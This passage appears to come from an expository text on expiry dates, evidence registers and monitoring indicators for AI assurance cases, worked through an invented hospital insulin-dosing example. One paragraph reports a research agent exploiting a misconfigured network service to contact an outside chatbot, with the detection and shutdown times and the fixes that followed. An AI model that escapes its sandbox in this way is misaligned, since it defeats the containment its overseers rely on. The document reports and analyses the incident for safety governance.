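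These periods are illustrative defaults that Srivastava did not derive from data. Severity also has little to do with how quickly evidence goes out of date. A spam filter does little harm when it fails, but spammers may get around it within weeks. The code for the dose ceiling protects patients from death, yet it might not change for years. It makes more sense to base the limits of the permission on severity, and the expiry of each piece of evidence on the expected speed of change.

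Measuring that speed is hard when errors are rare. Ward 6 makes about 1,800 entries a month. If one suggestion in 2,000 is dangerous, the ward should expect about one a month. If the rate triples, the average rises to nearly three, but about half of all months would still have two or fewer. Specialists would also have to check every suggestion to find the dangerous ones. Changes in the patients' ages, the share with kidney disease or the time nurses spend on each suggestion will show up sooner, and any of them could be a reason to bring an expiry date forward.

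A case can also expire after a stated amount of change. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case with a buffer for the gains expected from a year of better prompts and supporting software, and from some further training. Once the model's abilities exceed the buffer, the developer needs a new case. If a year's expected progress happens in four months, the case expires then, provided that somebody is measuring the progress.

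### A planning rule

The hospital could apply the same idea to error rates. The rule below is only an illustration, invented for this purpose and untested:

months of validity = (threshold − upper bound at test) / worst plausible monthly rise in error

For the specialists' review, the threshold is 0.002 and the upper confidence bound is 0.0015. If the clinicians think the rate of dangerous suggestions could rise by at most 0.0001 a month, the evidence lasts five months, until 15 July. For the seeded-error test, suppose nurses entered a dangerous dose after 12 of 100 errors, which gives an upper bound of about 19% against a limit of 25%. If this rate could rise by two percentage points a month, the evidence lasts three months, until 20 May.

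If a test only just passes, the permission it supports has to expire almost immediately. With 1,497 clean cases, the specialists would have met the limit of one in 500 but left no margin for any later rise in the rate. If the rate rises at the assumed pace, about 2,140 clean cases would support permission for six months and about 3,740 would support it for a year. The hospital can compare the cost of the larger test with the cost of testing twice.

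The worst plausible rise is the weakest input. The hospital might estimate it from other wards that have used similar software for longer, but the estimate is still a judgement, and doubling it halves the period.

The rule also assumes that errors increase gradually, so it fails for sudden changes. If the laboratory starts reporting blood sugar in a different unit, the rate of dangerous suggestions might jump overnight from one in 2,000 to one in 50, a rise that would take more than 16 years at 0.0001 a month. Only a reassessment after the change can deal with this. The rule also does not work for claims that allow no failures, such as the claim about the dose ceiling, because there is no margin to divide.

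### Who gives permission, and until when

Even a fully supported claim doesn't permit anyone to use the system. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process in which a writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for flaws. The red team either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back.

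The authorization is the decision-maker's permission. On Ward 6, the medical director might permit nurses to use model 4.2 for adult inpatients with type 2 diabetes, under the conditions in the claim, until 20 May. This authorization doesn't cover Ward 7 or model 4.3. Srivastava also requires the authorization to state which events would end it early and how someone would notice them.

Because an overdose can be fatal, the director must not be responsible for either the evaluation or the business case. Companies may find it difficult to separate these roles. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders are also responsible for OpenAI's commercial results, so this arrangement probably wouldn't meet R-BED's rule.

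An authorization cannot outlast the earliest hard expiry of any evidence it depends on. If the director signed until 31 August, then from 21 May the permission would depend on nurses catching most dangerous suggestions, with no usable evidence that they do. The accuracy review is valid until July, but it can't supply that evidence. The tier also limits the permission to 90 days, and the earlier date applies. On Ward 6, 90 days from 1 March is 30 May, so the permission ends before then, when the seeded-error test expires.

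The claim still runs to 31 August. The hospital should plan at least one more seeded-error test and another accuracy review before then. It should treat the claim as unresolved for any month that current evidence doesn't cover.

Because the hard expiry is optional, a team can lengthen its permission, up to the tier's maximum, by leaving the expiry blank. The safety committee should therefore ask for a written reason whenever evidence has no hard expiry, and should accept such reasons more readily for evidence about code than for evidence about people.

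### R-BED's five outcomes

Srivastava gives the decision-maker five outcomes to choose from:

| Outcome | What it means | Example on Ward 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | People may use the system within the stated limits | All the necessary claims are supported |
| Restrict | They may use it only under tighter conditions while evidence is incomplete | A pharmacist must approve every dose before a nurse gives it |
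| Escalate | A higher authority must decide, and use may not go beyond what someone has already authorized | The ward manager receives a request to include children |
| Remediate | The owner must fix a fault and have the system retested independently before extending its use | The software sometimes shows a suggestion based on an old reading |
| Stop | The owner suspends or retires the system | A patient is seriously injured |

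Renewal is a new Deploy decision with its own record and dates. Eight rules govern Deploy and Restrict:

1. The authorization has a named authorizer, a date and an expiry.
2. It states what would invalidate it and what monitoring would detect that.
3. Deploy is unavailable if an important claim is refuted, or if an absolute prohibition is refuted or unresolved. Claims about rates need a threshold set before the test.
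4. Deploy is also unavailable while a claim connected with serious harm is unresolved.
5. Restrict needs a stated scope, scale, duration and population. If a claim connected with serious harm is refuted or unresolved, a tested safeguard outside the model must also prevent that harm from reaching anyone.
6. A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works, and limits on the system's authority must operate outside the model.
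7. Where serious harm is possible, the evidence can't come only from the team that builds or runs the system, and the approver must be independent of the evaluation and the business case.
8. The record gives the remaining risk as an upper bound or admits that it is unknown, and never treats it as zero by default.

The fifth rule prohibits a common compromise, in which a hospital that is unsure about a system might try it on 5% of patients. Fewer people would be exposed, but each would face the same risk. In Srivastava's invented refund example, the company limits its pilot to 5% of customer requests for 30 days, but the permission also depends on two server-side checks, which block refunds above the limit and access to other customers' accounts. The company still can't choose Deploy, because it has no evidence from realistic use that unauthorized refunds never go through.

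Suppose Ward 6 hasn't yet run its seeded-error test. The sub-claim about nurses is unresolved and an overdose can kill, so the hospital can't choose Deploy. The dose ceiling isn't enough to justify Restrict, because a ceiling of 20 units doesn't protect a patient whose safe maximum is eight. A pharmacist's check of every dose might be enough, but only if the hospital has tested how many dangerous doses the pharmacists catch.

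Srivastava warns that the rules check only a record, so a system with a perfect record can still be unsafe if its tests were poor. Nobody has tested whether the rules block decisions experts would consider unsupported without also blocking many good ones.

### When evidence lapses during use

Suppose staff illness delays the new seeded-error test by two weeks. On 20 May the old test expires, the sub-claim about nurses becomes unresolved and the authorization ends. The hospital can continue under Restrict if it has a tested safeguard, such as the pharmacist's check. Otherwise it has to stop using the system until the new results arrive.

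R-BED allows exceptions, each with a recorded reason, an approver and its own expiry date. The director could grant two more weeks, but the record would have to show that the sub-claim remained unresolved during that time. If the hospital granted a second exception for the same test, the original expiry date would in effect become a review-by date.

Stopping also carries risks. Nurses who have used the software for almost three months may be out of practice at working out doses by hand. The hospital should plan the switch back to manual calculation when it signs the authorization, and schedule it for a weekday morning when doctors and pharmacists can help.

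Srivastava suggests default responses to other problems during use:

- If evidence is past its review-by date but hasn't expired, the owner reassesses it. The claim can stay supported until a stated retest deadline, but it can't justify extending the system to another ward.
- If serious harm occurs, the outcome is Stop until a review is complete.
- If a safeguard against serious harm fails a retest, the outcome is Escalate, or Stop if nothing else prevents the harm.
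- Repeated near misses of the same kind lead to Remediate.
- If there are more alerts than reviewers can handle, the outcome is Escalate, because nobody is monitoring an alert that nobody reads.

### What developers and regulators do now

Judging by how OpenAI applies it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines dates with events. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. It also assesses the whole framework at least every 12 months.

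OpenAI updates a report sooner if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example after further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. Its written justification for accepting a risk must include foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. These conditions are close to a list of invalidation triggers, which would benefit any assurance case.

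The six-month date is a review-by date, which leads to a decision about a report. Permission to offer the model continues if nobody acts. The exception for unchanged abilities is also doubtful, because OpenAI itself holds that a single test shows only the minimum a model can do. Someone has to test the model again to know that the abilities people can draw out of it haven't changed. OpenAI does provide for lighter tests when it suspects a change.

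Developers also tie reviews to stages of development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier comparison of companies' policies, found that tests typically took place during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

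In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the post, a model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release. These reviews are well timed, because staff use gives a model access to the internet, internal messages and source code. But a model that stays at one stage for a year gets no new review of this kind, so developers also need to set expiry dates.

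OpenAI has also suspended work after an unexpected event. On 20 September, a research agent exploited a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to halt the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. In R-BED's terms, this was a Stop followed by a Remediate. The event had refuted the claim that the models were cut off from the internet, regardless of that claim's review date.

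The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, sets no interval for validating a model and leaves the timing to the banks. The timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the available data. Banks should also monitor whether a model still works as their products, clients and markets change. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validating it if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This is looser than R-BED's Restrict, which would also require a tested safeguard where serious harm is possible.

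The guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore offers little direct help with a chatbot that advises loan officers, though a bank could still apply its principles.

Medical device certificates are an example of time-limited permission. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, limited them to five years and required makers of higher-risk devices to update a safety report at least once a year. Five years would be a very long time for a learned model whose supplier releases several versions a year.

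### Whether expiry dates do more harm than good

Expiry dates are open to the objection that they are arbitrary. Nobody can show that evidence about nurses is good on 20 May and useless on 21 May, and Srivastava has no data to support choosing 90 days instead of 80 or 120. The US bank guidance can be read as allowing for this objection, since it lets the timing depend on the model and its use.

An expiry date doesn't have to be exact to be useful. It requires the system's owner to act to keep the system running, whereas without a date somebody else has to notice a problem and persuade the hospital to act. Busy organizations tend to leave things as they are, so having a date probably matters more than whether the period is 80 days or 120. Setting the date too late is also worse than setting it too early, because an early date leads to an unnecessary test, while a late one exposes patients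 to a system that may have become dangerous.

The objection about complacency is more serious. Staff may treat a system as safe because its authorization is still valid, as a driver might ignore a soft brake pedal because the car passed its MOT in the spring. Buhl and colleagues report a similar criticism, that safety cases in general give a false sense of assurance. An expiry date could add to this by making the assurance look precise. A supplier that knows the date can also prepare specially for the review.

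Event triggers address part of this objection, because an incident can suspend the permission before its expiry date. Unannounced checks address another part, and Srivastava would reserve a share of the monitoring budget for random audits selected independently of the tiers. The hospital can also show nurses what would suspend the permission and when it ends.

Shortening every period would probably make complacency worse. A hospital with 40 AI systems, all on 90-day authorizations, would face about 160 renewals a year, or about three a week. Its safety committee would soon approve them automatically, just as tired nurses accept an AI's suggestions. The hospital would do better to keep short periods for the few systems that can cause serious harm and renew the others once a year, unless something prompts an earlier renewal.

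## Working out which evidence a change invalidates

Suppose the supplier of the insulin software replaces model 4.2 with model 4.3 on 10 April. None of the hospital's evidence has expired, and it is still true that the specialists found no dangerous dose among 2,000 of model 4.2's suggestions. But the nurses now see suggestions from model 4.3, which the claim doesn't cover. The hospital has to work out how much of its old evidence it can reuse.

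### A true result about an earlier version

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of Oma, who is renewing her passport with an AI agent's help. The agent checks her draft form and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent still has the successful check among its messages. That result is still true of the old draft, but it is not evidence that the new draft is ready.

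They set conditions for reusing such evidence. Every claim that an action depends on needs a "witness", an earlier entry in the agent's log that establishes the claim. The witness is current if no later entry invalidates it for that claim. The agent must not act if it cites an entry that doesn't exist, if a claim has no witness, or if a later event has made the witness stale and no current witness replaces it. In Oma's case, her edit makes the form check stale. The photograph check and her confirmation also concerned the old draft, so the agent needs new ones before it can mark the new draft as ready.

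An agent needs more than current evidence before it acts. Its sources must support what it asserts, it must have any permission the action requires, and the action must be allowed in the present situation. Similarly, a new accuracy review of model 4.3 wouldn't by itself permit nurses to use it, because the medical director authorized only model 4.2.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard enforcing these conditions lets through only permitted actions, provided the conditions are strict enough for the policy and the log matches what the system did. But someone has to specify which events invalidate which evidence. If nobody specifies that editing a field invalidates the form check, the old check will still count as current after an edit.

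Developers sometimes deliberately apply one model's test results to later models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes alert thresholds set below the levels of ability that cause concern. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the level of concern. The margin makes this more reasonable than ignoring the changes between models, but it may be too small if abilities improve quickly. The reviewers recommend asking developers to justify how long a case stays valid and to state in the case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

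### Following the damage through the argument

Kelly and McDermid developed a procedure for finding and repairing the parts of a safety case that a change affects. They had learned from discussions with Rolls-Royce engineers and from the literature that engineers struggled to recognize important changes, trace their indirect effects and justify their response. Safety cases often didn't record the assumptions that a change might break.

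The procedure uses a GSN diagram. Kelly and McDermid mention six steps but number and describe only five. The first three make up the damage phase and the last two the recovery phase.

1. Recognize the challenge. Someone has to look regularly for changes in the rules, the design, the way people use the system and the results from operation.
2. Find it on the diagram. The engineer puts a cross through the evidence, context or requirement that the change calls into question.
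3. Trace the impact. The engineer follows the links from that item to every claim the change might affect.
4. Choose a repair. The options are to weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence.
5. Repair the argument. The engineer starts with the highest damaged claim and works down until the evidence supports every claim again.

How a challenge spreads depends on where it starts. A challenge to evidence spreads up the tree to the claims that rely on that evidence. If the specialists' review turns out to be faulty, the accuracy claim loses its support, and the claim about entered doses, which depends on the accuracy claim, might lose its support too.

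A challenge to a claim's context spreads first to the claims below it, because they inherit that context. Suppose Ward 6 begins to admit patients recovering from surgery. The top claim is about "adult inpatients with type 2 diabetes on Ward 6", so the change could affect every branch that uses those words, and then the claims above those branches.

A challenge to a requirement often starts at the top of the assurance case. If the safety committee lowers the limit from one dangerous dose in 1,000 entries to one in 2,000, all the evidence is still true, but the calculated rate of 0.75 in 1,000 no longer meets the limit. The hospital then has to re-examine the figures lower in the case.

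These rules deliberately identify everything a change might affect, and an engineer then decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for each "no impact" decision. This is good advice, because one mistaken decision can hide all the damage to claims further up the argument.

Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor control system that must respond in under five seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. Engineers later discover a flaw in the analysis tool. This undermines the 2.7-second figure and might undermine the five-second claim, but the tests still support that claim with a wide margin. The engineers could accept the weaker argument or postpone repairing it. Kelly and McDermid think the best response is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool,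 after confirming that its assumption about the speed of each instruction still holds. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update the 2.7-second claim and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

The example shows two ways to make a case easier to maintain. With a safety margin, a claim still holds after small changes, and a second, independent kind of evidence can support a claim while engineers repair the first.

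The engineer also has to trace the effects of any repair, because it can challenge other claims. For example, if the hospital responds to model 4.3 by lowering the dose ceiling, some patients may receive too little insulin.

The procedure's main weakness is that a GSN diagram doesn't show when one piece of evidence depends on another. On Ward 6, the testers used the specialists' standard for a dangerous dose to choose which errors to plant in the seeded-error test. If a new guideline changes that standard, both pieces of evidence need checking, but the diagram connects them only through the claims above them. Kelly and McDermid recommend keeping a separate record of such links. They also consider software support vital for all but trivial cases.

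### R-BED's evidence register

Srivastava proposes recording the dependencies in advance, in what R-BED calls an Evidence Validity Register. Each piece of evidence has its own record. An entry for the specialists' review might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most one suggestion in 500 is dangerous |
| Test and supporting records | The specialists' report and the log of all 2,000 suggestions |
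| Configuration | Model 4.2, with the exact versions of its prompts, data feed and other components |
| Tested conditions | Complete records of past adult inpatients with type 2 diabetes |
| Date of the evidence | 15 February |
| Owner | The ward's lead pharmacist |
| Uncertainty | No dangerous doses in 2,000 cases; upper confidence bound 0.15% |
| Review-by date and hard expiry | 1 June and 15 July |
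| Invalidation triggers | A new model, a new dosing guideline or a new unit for blood sugar |
| Required reassessment | The specialists review suggestions for a new sample of patients |
| Dependencies | Critical: model, prompts and data feed. Peripheral: screen layout. The authorization depends on this evidence |

The configuration can cover the model, prompts, tools, permissions, sources the model searches, memory, workflow, data, safeguards and monitoring. Evidence about serious harm must have invalidation triggers.

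When a component changes, somebody classifies the change as a patch, minor or major. The effect on each piece of evidence depends on the size of the change and how strongly the evidence depends on that component:

| Size of change | Peripheral dependency | Relevant dependency | Critical dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Minor change | No effect | Review | Retest |
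| Major change | Review | Retest | Invalid |

"No effect" means the owner only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, but it can support the existing authorization until a stated deadline. "Invalid" evidence no longer supports the claim. Srivastava chose these default settings for illustration, and organizations may make them stricter.

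If the hospital treats model 4.3 as a major change, the specialists' review is no longer valid. The hospital must also repeat the seeded-error test if it declared the model relevant to that test. The analysis of the dose-ceiling code is unaffected. If the hospital treats the change as minor, it can keep using the specialists' review until the retest deadline and only has to reconsider the seeded-error test.

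The supplier's version number is a poor guide to the size of a change. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites a hypothesis-testing agent that was meant to report nonexistent effects at most 10% of the time. On one benchmark, it did so 8.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78.0% of the time with Claude Haiku 3.5. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason to treat a replacement model as a major change until tests show otherwise.

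Six rules govern the register:

1. Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, any change larger than a patch means a retest.
2. A claim becomes unresolved when its evidence is invalid. If its evidence needs a retest, the claim stays supported until the deadline but can't justify giving the system more authority.
3. If an authorization depends on evidence that becomes invalid or needs a retest, the decision-maker must review the authorization.
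4. The authorization can't outlast the hard expiry of evidence it depends on.
5. A supported claim about serious harm needs at least one record in the register, and expired evidence can't support it.
6. The table ignores the combined effect of many patches, so each organization should set its own limit on cumulative change.

### The refund agent under two changes

Srivastava applies the table to the hypothetical refund agent. Srivastava invented every count and assumed the dependencies, so the example shows how the rules work but provides no evidence that they work well.

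| Evidence | Patch to the prompt | Major model change |
|---|---|---|
| Forced refunds above the limit (0 of 60 completed) | No effect | Invalid |
| Forced access to other customers' accounts (0 of 60 succeeded) | No effect | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | No effect | Review |
| Drill measuring detection time | No effect | No effect |

After the prompt patch, the company records the change and the pilot continues. After the major model change, the claim that the server blocks refunds above the limit becomes unresolved, and the decision-maker has to review the authorization. By its own terms, the authorization also becomes invalid after any change of model version. Even a minor update would end it, although the register alone would let the company rely on the old refund test until the retest deadline.

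The refund test may not need to depend critically on the model, because the check runs on a separate server and the testers forced the agent to request the refunds. If Srivastava had declared the dependency "peripheral", a major model change would have required only a review. The stricter choice is still defensible, because a new model might find another way around the limit, such as splitting a large refund into several small ones. What a model change requires therefore depends on how someone judged the dependency when filling in the record.

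Classifying a prompt edit as a patch also takes judgement, because a short edit can have a large effect. If the insulin model's prompt specifies the unit for blood sugar, changing that one word could make most of its suggestions wrong. The hospital should classify a change by the harm it could cause.

### Dependencies nobody declared

R-BED's first rule protects against a blank record but not an incomplete one. Suppose the record for the seeded-error test lists the model and the workflow but omits the screen layout. If the supplier then moves the patient's record to a second screen, nurses may miss more errors, but the register will not show that the change affects the test. A safer rule would require an entry for every kind of component, with a written reason wherever the entry is "none".

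R-BED's list of components also omits the people who use the system and the people it affects. They can appear only under the tested conditions or the triggers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists a broader range of relevant changes, including new users and tasks, recalibrated sensors, network changes and newly discovered hazards. The hospital could use this list as a checklist when writing the triggers.

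No checklist can guarantee that the register is complete. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) concludes the same about a similar register for privacy claims, since reviewers can check only the ways of leaking information that somebody has listed. Separate claims can also fail in combination. In the paper's example, several institutions train a model together, and one safeguard hides a hospital's contribution while another limits what the finished model reveals. Someone who combines the model, the public list of members and the timing of each training round might still infer when the hospital took part. A change could therefore break a conclusion that depends on several records while leaving each record intact.

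### Small changes that add up

Suppose the supplier makes one small prompt change each month, and each raises the rate of dangerous suggestions by 0.0001. The specialists' upper confidence bound was 0.0015 and the limit is 0.002, so the fifth change uses up the margin. The hospital may never notice this if it compares each version only with the previous one.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping a case up to date with claims that compare each new version with the previous one. Such claims have the same weakness. If each version may be up to 5% worse than the last, ten updates could leave the system 63% worse than the original. The hospital should instead compare each new version with the last one it fully tested. It could also treat the fifth patch since that test as a minor change.

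Even if every update is fully tested, each bad version the supplier proposes is another chance for one to pass by luck. Sun and colleagues solve this by making the tests progressively stricter. They choose a total risk of ever approving a bad version and allow update number r a share of it proportional to 1/r². The shares never add up to more than the chosen total, however many updates there are.

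For Ward 6, keeping the total risk at 5% would require about 1,750 clean cases for the first update, 2,440 for the second and 4,050 for the tenth, compared with 1,497 for a single test. This is a lot of work if specialists have to judge every case.

Sun and colleagues could test with little effort because they used simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In one experiment, an AI system decided whether two drug products were equivalent, and in the other, whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each method 20 times. The systems were supposed to wrongly approve a product or feature at most 5% of the time. Without validation, the error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With the new method, they never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4%, and the systems' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of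 what the best valid updates would have given them. This is strong evidence for checking every update when realistic simulation is possible, but a hospital usually has no simulator that can determine the right insulin dose for a patient.

### Changes the supplier doesn't announce

The register is useless if nobody knows that a component has changed. Alglave and Cousot prove a general version of this. Suppose Oma edits her form before the readiness check and nothing records the edit. The safeguard cannot distinguish this case from one in which she made no edit, so it must accept both or reject both. More analysis of the same log can't help, so the system needs a new source of information, such as a service that observes edits.

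A hospital using a model over a network is in the same position. Its contract should require the supplier to keep model 4.2 available for a stated period and to announce every change. The hospital also needs a way to check for unannounced changes, such as running the same 60 stored patient records through the model every day and comparing the doses. If an update changed one dose in 20, the first day's comparison would have about a 95% chance of detecting it, assuming that an unchanged model always gives the same dose for the same record. A difference would show only that something had changed, but that is enough to trigger a review.

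Another option is to make some claims independent of the model. Sun and colleagues show that if fixed code computes every decision and the model can only choose among approved methods, the worst combination of choices can be tested once. The result holds for any model as long as the approved methods stay the same. The dose ceiling already works in a similar way. Accuracy can't be protected like this on Ward 6, because the model itself chooses the dose.

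### The cost of upkeep

Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, notes that a seemingly minor change can have a major impact and require painstaking analysis and completely new evidence. Jaradat proposes safety contracts, which state what each part of the system must provide for the others to work safely. For example, a contract for the laboratory's data feed could specify the unit and the maximum delay. If a new version of the feed still meets the contract, the hospital may not need to repeat the tests that depend on it. Jaradat describes the early findings as promising.

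Nobody knows what R-BED's register would cost to maintain. Srivastava hypothesises, but hasn't tested, that teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost and that this changes at least one decision or safeguard. The public software doesn't yet include the register, apart from a script that reproduces the refund example. A hospital with 40 AI systems and ten pieces of evidence for each would have 400 records, each with up to ten kinds of component to consider. Starting with the systems that can cause serious harm would make sense, because a neglected register could be worse than none if staff trust its "no effect" entries.

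### Retesting everything or only part

After a change, a full retest repeats every test, and a selective retest repeats only those the change seems likely to affect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted tests for minor changes, and says the whole system may need to be evaluated again when a robot's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour changes. It also warns against deploying an update just because its average score has improved.

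Selective retesting works best when engineers can trace which tests a change affects. They can often do this for ordinary software, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organization's AI agent, notes that they can't directly tell which test questions a change to such an agent affects. Asking a language model to choose the tests isn't a reliable substitute. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that repair software, finds that the model can omit relevant tests or include irrelevant ones. A new fault goes unnoticed if the test that would catch it is omitted, and an irrelevant test may cause the system to reject a correct repair.

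Rerunning only some tests after a change can greatly reduce costs. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compared 76 ways of choosing a subset of tests for AI programming agents. Its proposed method, which uses past results and records of how the agents worked, cut the cost of running the model by 90%. The method is meant for use between periodic full tests.

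These savings don't carry over directly to safety claims, because a subset of tests can estimate the average well and still omit the rare failure that matters most. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) adapted seven selection methods to AI agents and found that estimating the overall success rate and finding failures early require different strategies. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* measured how well partial tests estimated the full score, but not how many new faults they missed.

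On Ward 6, cutting the accuracy review by 90% would leave 200 cases. Even with no errors, these would support a limit on the error rate of only about one in 67. If the specialists chose the 200 hardest patients, they would be more likely to find a fault, but the result would no longer estimate the error rate for the whole ward. A selective retest is therefore a good way to reject a bad update quickly, but the hospital still needs the full number of cases to support its claim.

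The hospital can do a full retest with less work. Sun and colleagues reduce the number of simulations by running the new version and a reference analysis on the same data. The hospital could similarly run model 4.3 on the 2,000 stored records and compare its doses with those from model 4.2. If only 140 doses differ, the specialists need to judge only those 140, because they have already judged the others. This works as long as the dosing guideline hasn't changed and the supplier has never seen the records.

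The hospital can't reuse the same records forever. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that passes every time because it copies the right answer for each stored test case, but is wrong on all other cases. A supplier that learns which versions failed could gradually fit new ones to the stored records without intending to, so the hospital should regularly replace those records with records from new patients.

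## Monitoring whether the claims still hold in use

Reviews and retests happen on a planned date or after a change that somebody noticed. In between, nurses on Ward 6 enter about 60 doses a day, and any week's entries could show that the claim no longer holds. Srivastava therefore treats continuous monitoring as separate from calendar reviews, scheduled tests of the safeguards and reassessment after an event. Before monitoring starts, the hospital must decide which measurements would count against which claims.

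### Indicators that can refute a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to monitor whether safety claims still hold in use. The standard defines an SPI as a metric compared with a threshold, where the result is evidence for or against a particular claim in the safety case.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post that credits Aaron Kane as a co-author, explains the parts of this definition. The metric's values must come from measurement, not theory. The threshold depends on the rest of the case, since a camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough if other sensors detect them. The metric must also bear on a claim in the case, so how smoothly a car corners or how much nurses like the insulin software isn't an SPI unless a safety claim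 depends on it.

A claim is false if its SPI breaches the threshold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim may still be false when the SPI stays within the threshold. An SPI detects only some of the ways a claim can fail, just as incident reports on Ward 6 cover only some of the dangerous doses.

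Claims about rates need a carefully chosen threshold. The blog post gives the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident in one car doesn't refute the claim, because the budget may allow for it, so the operator has to look at the whole fleet. Ward 6 makes about 1,800 entries a month and allows one dangerous dose in 1,000. Two dangerous doses in a month would exceed that rate, but even at the calculated rate of 0.75 in 1,000, a ward would have two or more in about 39% of months. A threshold of five is better, because a ward exactly at the limit would reach it in only about 4% of months.

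With that threshold, the ward will miss some real problems. If the rate rose to three in 1,000, three times the limit, the count would still stay below five in 37% of months. False alarms also accumulate, and a ward exactly at the limit would have about a 20% chance of at least one in six months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) suggests confidence sequences as a remedy. These are error bounds that remain valid however often somebody checks the data.

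### Lagging and leading indicators

A lagging indicator counts events that have already happened, such as dangerous doses. A leading indicator gives warning before anyone is hurt, such as a rise in the share of suggestions that nurses accept within two seconds. Ratiu and colleagues report that lagging indicators alone don't satisfy UL 4600.

It is tempting to choose indicators from whatever the software already records. Hawkins and Ryan propose deriving them from the safety case instead. For Ward 6, this might give the following indicators, with invented thresholds except for the one-in-nine figure calculated earlier:

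| Claim or assumption | What would breach the threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses enter a dangerous dose at most once in 1,000 entries | Five or more dangerous doses in a month | Lagging |
| Nurses consider each suggestion before accepting it | Nurses accept more than 20% of a week's suggestions within two seconds | Leading |
| Patients with kidney disease account for at most one entry in nine | Their share of a month's entries exceeds one in nine | Leading |

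A breach of the second threshold refutes the sub-claim that nurses consider each suggestion. The claim about dangerous doses loses some of its support and becomes unresolved, but it isn't refuted. The hospital should therefore write the sub-claim first and attach the leading indicator to it.

Leading indicators are useful only if they predict harm. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing their predictions with the lagging results and recalibrating the indicators. If quick acceptances double on Ward 6 but dangerous doses don't increase over the next year, the two-second limit may be a poor warning sign.

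*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks the owner to specify, for each monitored condition, a metric, a threshold, how often the signal updates, what response is required and by when, and who confirms or resolves the event. The response might be one of R-BED's defaults. The hospital can trace a breach through the argument as it would any other change.

### When the indicators themselves fail

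According to Ratiu and colleagues, people who rely on SPIs implicitly argue that the indicators cover the safety case well enough, that staff collect and analyse breaches in time, and that the response works. They raise 11 challenges to this argument. For example, a large case has too many claims to monitor them all, a leading indicator may give too little warning, and staff may never find the cause of a breach.

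To find out whether these challenges are justified, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators. Four of them could work like this on Ward 6:

| What the meta-SPI detects | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A loss that no lower-level indicator foretold | A patient has a severe overdose while every leading indicator is within its threshold | An indicator is missing or too weak |
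| A repeated breach before staff have analysed the last one | Quick acceptances breach again while the pharmacist is still investigating | Staff can't keep up |
| A breach with no conclusive cause | Nobody can explain a rise in dangerous doses | The records lack necessary detail |
| A response that doesn't prevent further breaches | Quick acceptances continue after retraining | The ward needs a different response |

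The first is the most informative, but it can't detect anything until a loss has occurred. The hospital could apply the same check to near misses, such as a dangerous dose that a pharmacist intercepts. Ratiu and colleagues describe their list as incomplete and have not yet validated it.

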